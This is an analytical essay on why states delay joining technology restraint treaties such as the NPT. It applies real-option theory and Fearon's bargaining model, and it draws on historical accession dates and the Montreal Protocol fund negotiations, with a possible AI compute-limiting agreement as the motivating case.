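# The Value of Delaying Accession to Technology Restraint Treaties

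## How states join restraint treaties, and what joining costs them

A technology restraint treaty is an agreement in which states promise to give up a dangerous technology, stop it spreading, or keep it within limits. One of the most widely joined is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. Its parties have never amended it, so a government considering it in 1995 read the same eleven articles as one in 1968. Ireland signed and ratified it on the opening day, France and China joined in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Cuba in 2002. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A late joiner is a state that could have joined at the start but did so years later. A holdout is a state that stays outside, for a time or for good.

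States joined the NPT at different times partly because some had more to give up. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* summarises a secret US Defense Department memorandum from early 1963, which named eight countries that would probably be able to make nuclear weapons within ten years. Of these, Canada ratified in 1969 and Sweden in 1970. West Germany and Italy followed in 1975, Japan in 1976 and China in 1992, while India and Israel are still outside the treaty. But capability can't explain all the differences. Kuwait wasn't on the list, yet it took 21 years to get from signature to ratification. And the four states that voted against the text in the UN General Assembly in June 1968 (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) are all parties now.

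States would face the same choice between joining early and joining late with an AI restraint agreement, which would limit the development of frontier AI (the most capable general AI systems at a given time). It might, for instance, cap the computing power developers use in training. No such agreement was in force in early December 2026.

### Signing, ratifying and acceding

A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and becomes bound when it later ratifies. A state that did not sign can do both in one step by acceding. Under Article IX of the NPT, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), any state could sign until the treaty came into force, and any state that had not signed by then could accede at any time. To ratify or accede, a state deposits a formal document with one or more of three "depositary" governments, in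 London, Moscow and Washington. The treaty came into force once those three and forty other signatories had ratified it. Each state that has joined since then has been bound from the day it deposited its document. A new state can also join by succession, taking over the treaty commitments of an older one.

A state can sign a treaty without ratifying it, often because the government signs but the legislature must then agree, as in many countries. The United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which outlaws nuclear explosions, in 1996, but the Senate refused to ratify it. The NPT sets no deadline for ratification, so a signatory can delay indefinitely.

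Several governments signed the treaty years before they ratified it. Japan, Singapore, Australia and Indonesia all signed in the last few weeks before it came into force and closed for signature. Australia ratified in 1973, Japan and Singapore in 1976, and Indonesia in 1979. Presumably they wanted some credit for intending to join while leaving the binding decision for later. A signature date on its own is therefore weak evidence that a government had decided to join.

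### What each class of party promises

A state's obligations on joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty depend on whether it counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The cut-off was eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a device after seeing the final text.

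The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and keep their weapons. Under Article I they promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article VI they promise, along with every other party, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no timetable. These obligations are fairly light, and waiting did not add to them for France and China, which could join as nuclear-weapon states in either 1970 or 1992. A state that first tested after 1966 cannot join as one. That cutoff is fixed in practice, because changing it would mean amending the treaty. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked inspection body.

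Non-nuclear-weapon states take on much heavier obligations. Under Article II they promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Under Article III they accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all their nuclear material and facilities, not only imported ones. A late joiner must begin talks with the IAEA on an inspection agreement no later than the day it deposits its accession document, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months.

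The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature before its inspection rules were written. According to *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (CSSS/JMCNS, 2019), governments settled the model inspection agreement only in April 1971. The founding parties without nuclear weapons had therefore promised to accept inspections without knowing how far they would reach, while a government that waited until 1971 could read the rules first. The rules were a compromise, because industrial states wanted inspections to interfere as little as possible with the running and cost of their power stations. Inspectors counted declared material at known sites and did not search for hidden plants. Most of the inspection effort went to Canada, West Germany and Japan simply because they had large civil nuclear industries, even as they came to seem unlikely to build nuclear weapons.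 To share the burden, the three nuclear-weapon states then in the treaty offered parts of their own civil industry for inspection.

In return, Article IV confirms each party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties undertake to exchange equipment, materials and know-how as fully as possible. How much of this trade a state lost by staying outside the treaty depended on the exporters. Article III forbids parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards, but exporters disagreed for years about what that required of customers outside the treaty. Canada and the United States thought it required inspection of everything nuclear in the buyer's country, while others thought it covered only the exported items. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main exporters' club, adopted the stricter reading, which made it harder for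 states outside the treaty to buy nuclear goods even though the treaty's text had not changed.

A state that joins also loses some legal cover. A holdout can build a bomb without breaking any NPT promise, but a party that builds one gives other governments firm grounds for coercion, as CSSS/JMCNS point out. Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 but ran a secret weapons programme. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to eliminate the programme, and inspectors went in.

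A state that joins can still leave. Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and say what the events were. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that only that one day remained, and declared itself out the next day. Lawyers still disagree about whether this was valid.

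Iran, which signed on the opening day and ratified in early 1970, has also been considering withdrawal. Its members of parliament were debating it in mid-November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Later that month Ebrahim Azizi, chair of parliament's national security committee, said that members were ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leaders decided on it, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета.

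A party can thus legally withdraw in three months, but it cannot take back what inspectors have already learned about its facilities, and by giving notice it alerts other states to what it may do next. These drawbacks of leaving matter a good deal for any argument about waiting to join.

The length of the commitment also changed. Article X provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Argentina had acceded three months earlier, while the question was still open, and Chile acceded two weeks after the extension.

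### Who joined when

The table gives the dates for eight countries that had a weapons programme, a large civil nuclear industry or at least the prospect of one. The dates come from the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Time is counted from 1 July 1968.

| Country | Signed | Became bound | Route | Years after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
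| South Korea | 1 July 1968 | 23 April 1975 | Ratification | 6.8 |
| Italy | 28 January 1969 | 2 May 1975 | Ratification | 6.8 |
| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 | Ratification | 7.9 |
| South Africa | Did not sign | 10 July 1991 | Accession | 23.0 |
| China | Did not sign | 9 March 1992 | Accession | 23.7 |
| France | Did not sign | 3 August 1992 | Accession | 24.1 |
| Argentina | Did not sign | 10 February 1995 | Accession | 26.6 |
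| India | Did not sign | Not a party | None | None |

Other lists differ by a few days because a state could deposit its document in three capitals on different dates, but the differences are not substantive. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *署名・批准（加盟国）* gives the date for each capital: China deposited in London on 9 March 1992, in Moscow on 12 March and in Washington on 17 March. Two of the depositaries, the United States and Britain, use 9 March, in the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) and in a parliamentary answer, Hansard's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). For France, the treaty-series entry in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993) gives 3 August, with the proviso that the London deposit was the one that counted.

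Overall membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew unevenly. The treaty started with 46 parties. Year-end counts by CSSS/JMCNS show 97 parties in 1975, 114 in 1980, 133 in 1985 and 141 in 1990. *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, by Singapore's Centre for International Law (CIL), gives 191 as of May 2026. The Arms Control Association counts 190, probably because it leaves out North Korea.

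Much of the jump after 1990 came from newly independent states rather than from governments changing their minds. Of the 52 states that joined from 1991 onwards, 22 had emerged from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia. They could not have joined in 1968 because they did not exist as independent states or had lost their independence, so their accession dates can't be used to judge whether a state benefits from waiting.

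### Four things that look like delay

Even when a state did join late, the dates alone don't show what its government was doing in the meantime. It may have been waiting for information, finishing a weapons programme, holding out for better terms, or completing its domestic procedure. These reasons are easy to confuse from outside, and they have very different implications. If a government learned nothing while a bill sat in committee, for example, its lateness is no evidence for the value of learning. One way to distinguish the reasons is to ask whether the state would have joined sooner if it had received an answer to a question, completed its programme, won a concession, or found a free slot in parliament.

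Public statements are a poor guide to why a state delays joining. In 1968 China refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory, while France stayed out but promised to behave as though it were a member. Yet both countries acceded within five months of each other in 1992. Internal papers are a better guide, and each kind of delay should leave different evidence in them.

A government that is waiting for information should have a written record of what it wants to know. The best evidence would be a cabinet paper or ministry memorandum that identifies an open question, such as how intrusive inspections will be or whether a rival will join, and estimates when an answer is likely. The decision should then follow the answer. If no question was recorded, or nobody tried to answer it, that suggests the government was refusing to join without saying so.

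If a state delayed in order to finish a programme, the diplomatic archive may contain very little about it. The evidence would be in budgets, test schedules and production records, which would show that work continued during the delay and that the state joined soon after its last test or after dismantling its weapons. South Africa is the clearest warning against relying on what was public at the time. It acceded in July 1991, but its government did not admit until two years later that it had built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before joining. Because of the cut-off date, finishing a bomb could not have given South Africa the status of a nuclear-weapon state, so any benefit from the programme had to come from outside the treaty.

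A state holding out for better terms must make a demand of somebody able to meet it, and ideally the other side's archive will contain a record of that demand. Accession soon after a concession, when little else has changed, would be strong evidence that the state had been holding out. Formal declarations can also help, because they can set out what a government expects from the bargain. JAEA lists Italy, Japan and South Korea among the states that attached one to their signature. But a declaration may equally be meant to reassure voters at home, so it needs support from the negotiating record.

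Slow domestic procedure is the least dramatic explanation for delay and probably the one that historians of grand strategy most readily overlook. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, studied how long European countries took to accept 61 environmental treaties. She tested for links with national wealth, quality of life, public concern and research spending, all of which could slow or speed ratification without any government deliberately delaying. The signs of procedural delay are a bill waiting its turn, a change of government that restarts the process, and similar delays over treaties that nobody opposed.

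Timing can sometimes show that this explanation is incomplete. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the NPT on different dates in 1968 and 1969, but all ratified it on 2 May 1975. All five belonged to Euratom, the European atomic energy community, whose members had negotiated a joint inspection agreement with the IAEA. Five legislatures would not finish on the same day by chance, so at least the last part of the delay must have been coordinated.

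## The case that waiting preserves a valuable option

Of the reasons to delay, waiting for information has the most developed theory, which economists worked out for decisions about forests, mines and factories. When a choice is hard to undo and the chooser will know more next year, it is easy to overlook that choosing now gives up the chance to choose better later.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, brought this idea into environmental economics, as did Claude Henry in the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest that can be either preserved or turned into farmland. A preserved forest can still become farmland next year, once biologists know more about what lives in it, but farmland can't become the old forest again. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison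 picks the use with the larger total expected benefits, without accounting for the fact that preserving the forest for now leaves both uses open.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel 1982; journal version 1986) begins with a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would permanently damage the park, but the government can reverse a decision to defer at any time. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a definite margin.

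Joining a restraint treaty is hard to reverse, because the state dismantles facilities, its specialists find other work and inspectors learn what it has. Staying out leaves it free to join later. So a government that expects only a small net benefit from membership may have good reason to wait, even if it likes the treaty and doubts that it will ever want the weapon. While it waits, it holds an option in the financial sense, a right to act later without a duty to do so. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought this way of thinking to a wide audience, and they count the lost option as part of the cost of committing to an investment.

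The argument depends on four conditions. The government must be uncertain about something that affects whether it should join, and joining must be hard to undo. Waiting must bring useful information, since a government that will know no more next year gains nothing by delaying. Finally, the government must still be able to join later.

The NPT meets the last condition unusually well, since a state can accede at any time to a text that has never changed. Yet governments may overlook the option to wait. Livermore (2013), in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, argues that officials often treat a decision they could postpone as now or never. His example is the US Interior Department, which he says sells offshore oil leases too early because its cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of waiting. A ministry makes the same mistake if it only compares joining now with never joining.

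### A worked example

Suppose treaty membership is worth 100 to a state, and there is a 40% chance that a serious threat appears within a year. If it does, the weapons programme that the state must renounce to join would be worth 200. Staying out for good counts as zero, and each figure is a total valued at the date of joining.

If the state joins now, it gains 100 for certain and faces a 40% chance of losing 200, so the expected value of joining is 100 − 0.4 × 200 = 20. Since this is positive, joining would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

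The state could instead wait a year, see whether the threat appears, and join only if it doesn't. There is a 60% chance that it joins and gets 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit today, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54. That is 34 more than joining now, even though joining now also has a positive expected value.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows.

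| Change to the example | Value of joining now | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 54 | 34 |
| Staying out for the year costs 34 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A member can leave at a cost of 30 | 49.2 | 54 | 4.8 |
| A member can leave at no cost | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| The offer has a 63% chance of lapsing | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The threat has only a 5% chance of appearing | 90 | 85.5 | −4.5 |
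| The answer takes 11 years to arrive | 20 | 18.8 | −1.2 |

A state that stays out might lose nuclear trade or arouse its neighbours' suspicion. A loss of 34 is large compared with a membership worth 100, but not absurd for a state whose power stations run on imported fuel.

The right to leave changes the result more than anything else in the table. If the threat appears, a member with that right leaves, loses 30 next year (27 in today's terms) and recovers its programme. Joining now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 27 = 49.2, which removes almost all the advantage of waiting. If the loss from leaving is less than about 17, the state does better to join at once. In practice, that loss includes rebuilding whatever the state dismantled, so it is likely to be much larger for a state with a working programme than for one that never had any.

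The state should wait only if it expects an answer within about ten years, because a benefit ten years away is worth only a third as much as the same benefit today. France, China, South Africa and Argentina all stayed out of the NPT for more than 20 years. At this discount rate, no single piece of news could justify waiting that long to join a treaty that was already worth joining at the start. Those governments either saw little value in joining at first or were not simply waiting for an answer.

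### Only bad news justifies waiting

Ben Bernanke, later chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) that an investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the expected gain from waiting. That gain is the probability that new information will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

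In the treaty example, the probability that joining is a mistake is 0.4. The mistake would leave the state 100 worse off, since it would gain a membership worth 100 but lose a programme worth 200. The expected gain from avoiding it is therefore 40. The expected loss from delay is 6, because there is a 60% chance that the state joins anyway and gets its 100 a year late. Subtracting 6 from 40 gives 34, as before.

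This gain comes only from avoiding bad news. Suppose membership turns out to be worth 150 when no threat appears. The state would get the extra 50 whether it joined this year or next, but the loss from delay rises from 6 to 9. The gain from waiting therefore falls to 31, which gives the state a small reason to join sooner. If instead the threat would make the programme worth 250, joining now is worth nothing and the gain from waiting rises to 54. Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, credits Bernanke with formulating this asymmetry as the "Bad News Principle".

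A government can use this principle to test its reasons for delay by asking what it could learn that would make it regret having joined. Examples include a rival's secret programme, an ally's decision to withdraw its protection, and inspections that expose commercial secrets. The hope of more technical aid for members in future fails the test, because an early member would receive the aid too.

Bernanke draws two further, counterintuitive conclusions. The first is that a project's expected value is a poor guide to when to commit to it. It can be right to commit at once to a project with a small expected benefit and defer one with a very large benefit, provided that only the larger one carries a risk of regret that will soon be resolved. The second is that uncertainty nobody expects to shrink has no effect on when to commit. A government that says it can never be sure of its neighbour's intentions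 may have a reason to stay out permanently, but this uncertainty doesn't justify waiting.

### Two measures of the value of waiting

Economists use two measures of option value, and they are easy to mix up. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates them.

Quasi-option value, a concept from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is how much learning adds to the value of waiting for a state that has already decided to wait. In the example, waiting and then learning about the threat is worth 54. Waiting, learning nothing and joining next year is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the quasi-option value is 54 − 18 = 36.

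Real option value, which comes from Dixit and Pindyck, is the net gain from being able to postpone at all. It compares the best the state can do when it may wait with the best it can do when it must decide now or never:

max(20, 54) − max(20, 0) = 34

The two measures differ here by 2, which is the loss from putting off a membership worth 20 for a year and learning nothing. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the measures are formally equivalent, since the right to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns by waiting. Fisher is right about the reason for waiting, but under Traeger's definitions the amounts can still differ. The terms are still used inconsistently. The OECD chapter, for instance, defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate choices, and that gain is 34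 in this example.

The difference matters when a government isn't sure it will get an answer. Each percentage point of probability that the answer arrives adds 0.36 to the value of waiting, while a wasted year subtracts 2. The state should therefore wait if it has even a 6% chance of learning whether the threat is real. This low threshold depends on the assumption that a year outside the treaty does the state almost no harm. If the loss were 10 a year, the state would need a one-in-three chance of an answer.

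### When to join if values keep changing

Real governments don't receive one answer on a known date. The value of membership drifts as rivals arm or disarm and as trade rules change. McDonald and Siegel solved this version of the problem, and Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a clear derivation. The value of a project, V, follows a random walk in percentage terms, and the investor can pay a fixed cost I at any time to obtain it. The best policy is to wait until V reaches a trigger level:

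V* = I × b / (b − 1)

where

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² )

For a treaty, V is the present value of the benefits of membership, such as a rival's restraint, access to nuclear trade and better standing. I is what the state gives up for good by joining: its weapons programme, some secrecy and the money spent on inspections. The interest rate is r, and σ is the volatility of V, measured as the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The payout rate, δ, is the share of V that a member enjoys each year and a holdout misses. Because b is always greater than 1, the trigger is always above I, so a state should never join as soon as V equals I.

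With r and δ both at 4% and volatility at 20%, b equals 2, so the state should join once membership is worth twice what it gives up, I. At 40% volatility, b falls to about 1.37, and the state should wait until membership is worth about 3.7 times I. If I is 50, the state should join when membership is worth 100 at the lower volatility and about 187 at the higher.

The payout rate has the opposite effect. If non-members missed nothing from year to year, δ would be zero and no state would have a reason to stop waiting. At 20% volatility, doubling δ from 4% to 8% lowers the trigger from 2 to about 1.4 times I. Exporters who refuse to sell to states outside the treaty raise δ, so a tighter export rule can bring a holdout closer to joining.

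McDonald and Siegel also allow for an opportunity that may suddenly vanish. A yearly chance of losing it has the same effect as raising the discount rate by that amount. If the offer of membership had a 10% chance of lapsing each year, the trigger at 20% volatility would fall from 2I to about 1.5I.

The simple formula treats the state's sacrifice as fixed, although in the worked example the programme's value is the uncertain part. McDonald and Siegel solve the case in which both V and I vary. In that case, the state should join when the ratio of V to I reaches a trigger level, which rises with the ratio's volatility. If the two values tend to rise together, much of the movement cancels out and the state has less reason to wait. If a crisis makes the weapon more valuable and the treaty less so, the ratio swings widely and the trigger rises.

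These quantities have no market price. An oil company can estimate volatility from oil futures, but a foreign ministry has nothing similar for the value of a rival's promise. Pindyck points out that without traded assets that track a project's value, theory can't determine the correct discount rate. The formula also assumes that value moves in small steps, whereas a nuclear test or a coup can change a state's calculation suddenly. So a multiple of 2 or 3.7 is not an estimate for any actual government. The formula is more useful for showing which changes should speed up accession and which should slow it.

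Estimates of option value vary widely even in environmental economics, where researchers have tried to measure it. The OECD chapter describes work by Bulte and colleagues on Costa Rican forests, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the implied compensation for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. Nobody appears to have made a comparable estimate for a security treaty.

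### Staying out can be irreversible too

The theory favours whichever choice keeps more possibilities open, and sometimes that means joining. The OECD chapter illustrates this with climate change. A government that delays emission cuts avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet warms in the meantime and some of the damage is permanent. Both choices involve irreversible losses, so which one the theory favours depends on the size of those losses.

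A holdout faces similar risks. If its rival starts a weapons programme because the state stayed out, joining later may not persuade the rival to stop. The state's own programme may also become harder to give up as laboratories and careers come to depend on it. In the worked example, a one-in-five chance of a permanent loss worth 170 is enough to cancel the whole gain from waiting. A state that has no programme to lose and can leave the treaty easily may keep more options open by joining early.

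A deeper problem with applying these models to states is that they assume news about the threat arrives in the same way whether or not the state joins. That is reasonable for a firm watching the oil price, but often not for a state watching a neighbour, because the neighbour reacts to what the state does. Suppose that joining reassures the neighbour and cuts the chance of a threat from 40% to 20%. Joining now is then worth 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 60, which beats the 54 from waiting. Joining now is better whenever it cuts the chance to below 23%. A government that ignores how its own decision affects its neighbour's behaviour will wait too long.

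This seems the most serious weakness in the case for waiting, at least between rivals. It matters less for a state whose main worry is something it can't influence, such as a distant great power's reliability or the cost of inspections.

### When a delay isn't an option

Another objection comes from business strategy. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that not every sequence of investments is a real option. Strictly, an option has a defined later choice and a clear point at which the holder gives up. When a firm explores a new field, its work keeps turning up new aims and uses, so its managers can nearly always find a reason to carry on, and there is no longer a clear point at which to stop.

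Critics replied that better management could fix this. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, answered that better implementation would not remove the problem, because a firm that enforces strict rules for abandoning projects will lose some of the discoveries that exploration was supposed to produce.

The same difficulty arises for a government that says it is keeping its options open. Suppose it stays outside a treaty to see whether a rival will arm. Five years later the rival hasn't armed, but the government's own nuclear laboratory now has a role in naval propulsion and a minister who defends it. The government finds a new reason to wait, even though it has learned what it was waiting to find out. Calling this an option makes it look as if the government planned the delay, when it has only drifted. A government can guard against this by deciding in advance which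 facts would lead it to join and when it will review them.

The arithmetic holds despite the objection, so a state still gains by waiting if it has a clear question, can expect an answer and is really willing to act on it. But the objection narrows the range of cases in which waiting is worthwhile, and it puts the burden of proof on those who call a long delay prudent.

### Committing in part

Governments can also take a smaller step that leaves the main decision open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), written by an investor, models much the same choice for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can deploy a system fully now, run a limited pilot, or wait. A pilot costs money and earns no operating income, but the company learns from it and can still decide not to go further.

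In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting if and only if the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot, because greater uncertainty raises the value of waiting too. In both cases the company can walk away from a bad outcome, while the value of full deployment depends only on the average outcome.

The closest equivalent in treaty practice is to sign without ratifying, though states could sign the NPT only until 1970. By Tewari's test, signing is better than plain waiting only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. One benefit might be useful knowledge, since a signatory may get a seat in talks about inspections, or confidential explanations from states that want it to ratify. In the worked example, waiting is worth 36 to a state with only an even chance of learning about the threat. If signing made the state certain to learn,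 its position would be worth 54, so it could accept drawbacks of up to 18 in return.

Signing has drawbacks, however. A government that signs and then refuses to ratify may look worse than one that never signed, and other states may relax because they assume ratification will follow. Signing may also strengthen the treaty's supporters at home, which is a drawback only for leaders who wanted to keep both choices open.

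Other partial steps can work in the same way. A state can invite inspectors into some of its facilities, or promise to follow the rules without joining, as France did in 1968. Either step tests how others respond while leaving much of the programme intact. But partial commitments are easy to withdraw, which limits what the state gives up and may also make them less reassuring to other states.

A treaty's design also affects whether it is better to wait. In Tewari's model, an early adopter gains more if it can upgrade its system as the technology improves, and above a certain level of adaptability, immediate adoption is best. Joining a treaty early should likewise be safer if members can revise its limits as they learn. The NPT offers little of this flexibility because it is so hard to amend, although its original 25-year term gave early parties one fixed point at which to reconsider.

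Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some results for an all-or-nothing choice need changing when the decision-maker can pick any level in between, as when a state can choose how much to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from Resources for the Future, finds that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised. But the effect fails for a decision-maker who strongly dislikes benefits that vary over time, as a government that needs steady results before each election might.

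## The case that states delay to win better terms

A government may stay out of a treaty even when it has nothing left to learn about it. It knows what it would give up by joining, and it would rather join than see the treaty fail, but it expects a better offer if it holds out. It delays in order to change the terms, whereas a state that is waiting for information takes them as given.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) offers the clearest model of this kind of delay. Earlier theorists had mostly treated cooperation between states as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains in the short run by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Fearon objected that there are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, so states must agree on one before they can enforce it.

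### Two deals and a war of attrition

Fearon's model has a bargaining phase followed by an enforcement phase. In the bargaining phase, two states choose between two deals, x and y, each a number between 0 and 1 that sets State 1's share in every period. State 2 gets the rest. Because x is larger, State 1 prefers x and State 2 prefers y, but both prefer either deal to none. Each state decides how long to hold out, and the first to concede gives the other its preferred deal. Until then, both bear a cost in every period, c1 for State 1 and c2 for State 2. Economists call this a war of attrition, because each state bears the cost of delay in the hope that the other will concede first.

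In the enforcement phase, the states live under the deal they chose, and each can gain for a while by cheating. Once the other side notices, cooperation ends for good.

One side may give way immediately. If neither does, the expected time until agreement is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

where r is the discount rate, the rate at which both states mark down benefits that arrive later. The table shows how the delay responds to each quantity.

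| x | y | Cost to each state | r | Expected delay (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3.3 |

The average wait of 8 periods in the first row can be derived from the payoffs. The better deal is worth an extra 0.4 per period indefinitely, or 0.4 / 0.05 = 8 in total at a 5% discount rate. State 1 loses about 0.5 in each further period it holds out, made up of the 0.3 it could have had under the worse deal and a direct loss of 0.2. It will hold out only if State 2 has at least a 6.25% chance of conceding in that period, since 6.25% of 8 is 0.5. State 2 faces the same calculation, so the chance that one or the other concedes is about 12.5% per period, which gives an average wait of 8 periods.

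The model explains why states hold out, but it also implies that, once the stand-off has begun, they gain nothing on average by carrying on. Each state is exactly indifferent between conceding now and continuing. The winner gets better terms, but the expected losses from delay cancel out the expected gain.

### Why patience slows agreement

Fearon found that when states care more about the future, a deal is easier to enforce but not always easier to reach. Most theorists had assumed that caring more about the future makes cooperation easier in general.

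A deal is enforceable if

r × D ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − s)]

for both states. Here D is the time it takes to detect cheating, a is what a cheat gains per period until then, c is the state's cost of having no cooperation, and s is its share of the deal. Suppose that a is 1.5, c is 0.2 and the worse-off state gets 0.3. The right-hand side is then about 0.35. At a 5% discount rate the deal survives if inspectors catch a cheat within about seven periods, and at 10% they have only half as long. So halving the discount rate gives inspectors twice the time, but it also doubles the expected wait for a deal, from 4 periods to 8. A patient state values the better terms more, because it will enjoy them for longer, and it minds less about getting them late.

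States also have more reason to fight over a treaty's terms at the start if they expect it to last for decades. If the gains from cooperation will soon disappear, it makes little sense to spend time fighting over how to divide them.

This result is hard to test because nobody can observe a government's discount rate directly. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* avoided the problem with laboratory bargaining, where the experimenter sets the probability that play continues. A higher probability led to more costly breakdowns. But the experiment tested a different model, in which one player expects to grow stronger and the other strikes before that happens, so it only indirectly supports the claim about holding out.

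If neither deal is enforceable, states have no reason to bargain hard over which one to adopt, because a government can refuse forever or concede without intending to comply. Serious bargaining is therefore a sign that governments think a treaty could work. Fearon applies this argument to the Cold War. Arms control talks in the 1950s were largely for show, partly because the Soviet Union rejected inspection on its territory. Serious bargaining began in the 1960s, first over a ban on nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and then over missiles that satellites could count.

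Even so, Fearon thinks disagreement over terms was the bigger obstacle. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the arms race was expensive but expected it to wear down the Soviet Union first.

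### Who gives way

The simple model predicts the winner poorly. If only State 2's cost rises from 0.2 to 0.7, State 1 becomes twice as likely as State 2 to concede first, because State 2 will bear the higher cost only if its chance of winning rises to match. This seems an unlikely account of real negotiations.

Fearon's other version is more believable. Each state knows its own cost but not its rival's, which could lie anywhere between 1 and 2, and the whole benefit is at stake (x = 1, y = 0). At a 5% discount rate, a state with a cost of 2 concedes at once, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about 8 periods, and one with a cost of 1.2 holds out for about 22. Delay now conveys information, because only a state that can live without the agreement will hold out for long, and by doing so it shows its rival that its cost is low. The state that minds the status quo least therefore tends to win.

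### China, India and the ozone layer

The clearest case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original text required a 50% cut in CFCs but gave developing countries with low consumption ten more years to comply.

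China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) traces their demands. Both governments thought that rich countries had caused the ozone problem and should pay the full extra cost of solving it. China proposed an international fund at a London conference in March 1989, and wanted free substitutes for CFCs. India wanted the technology itself, so that it wouldn't depend on foreign manufacturers. According to a newspaper report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, both said it would be difficult to sign until a fund existed.

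China and India had a strong bargaining position because of the CFCs they might later produce. They used only a small share of the world's CFCs but had over a third of its people, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the rules.

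The parties gave way in London in June 1990. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives the amounts. The parties set up a fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers came in. The fund would cover "all agreed incremental costs" of developing members, meaning the extra cost of complying. The parties also promised to take every practicable step to transfer substitutes and technology on fair terms. India's delegate said the new text met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend signing. China's delegate promised to recommend ratification.

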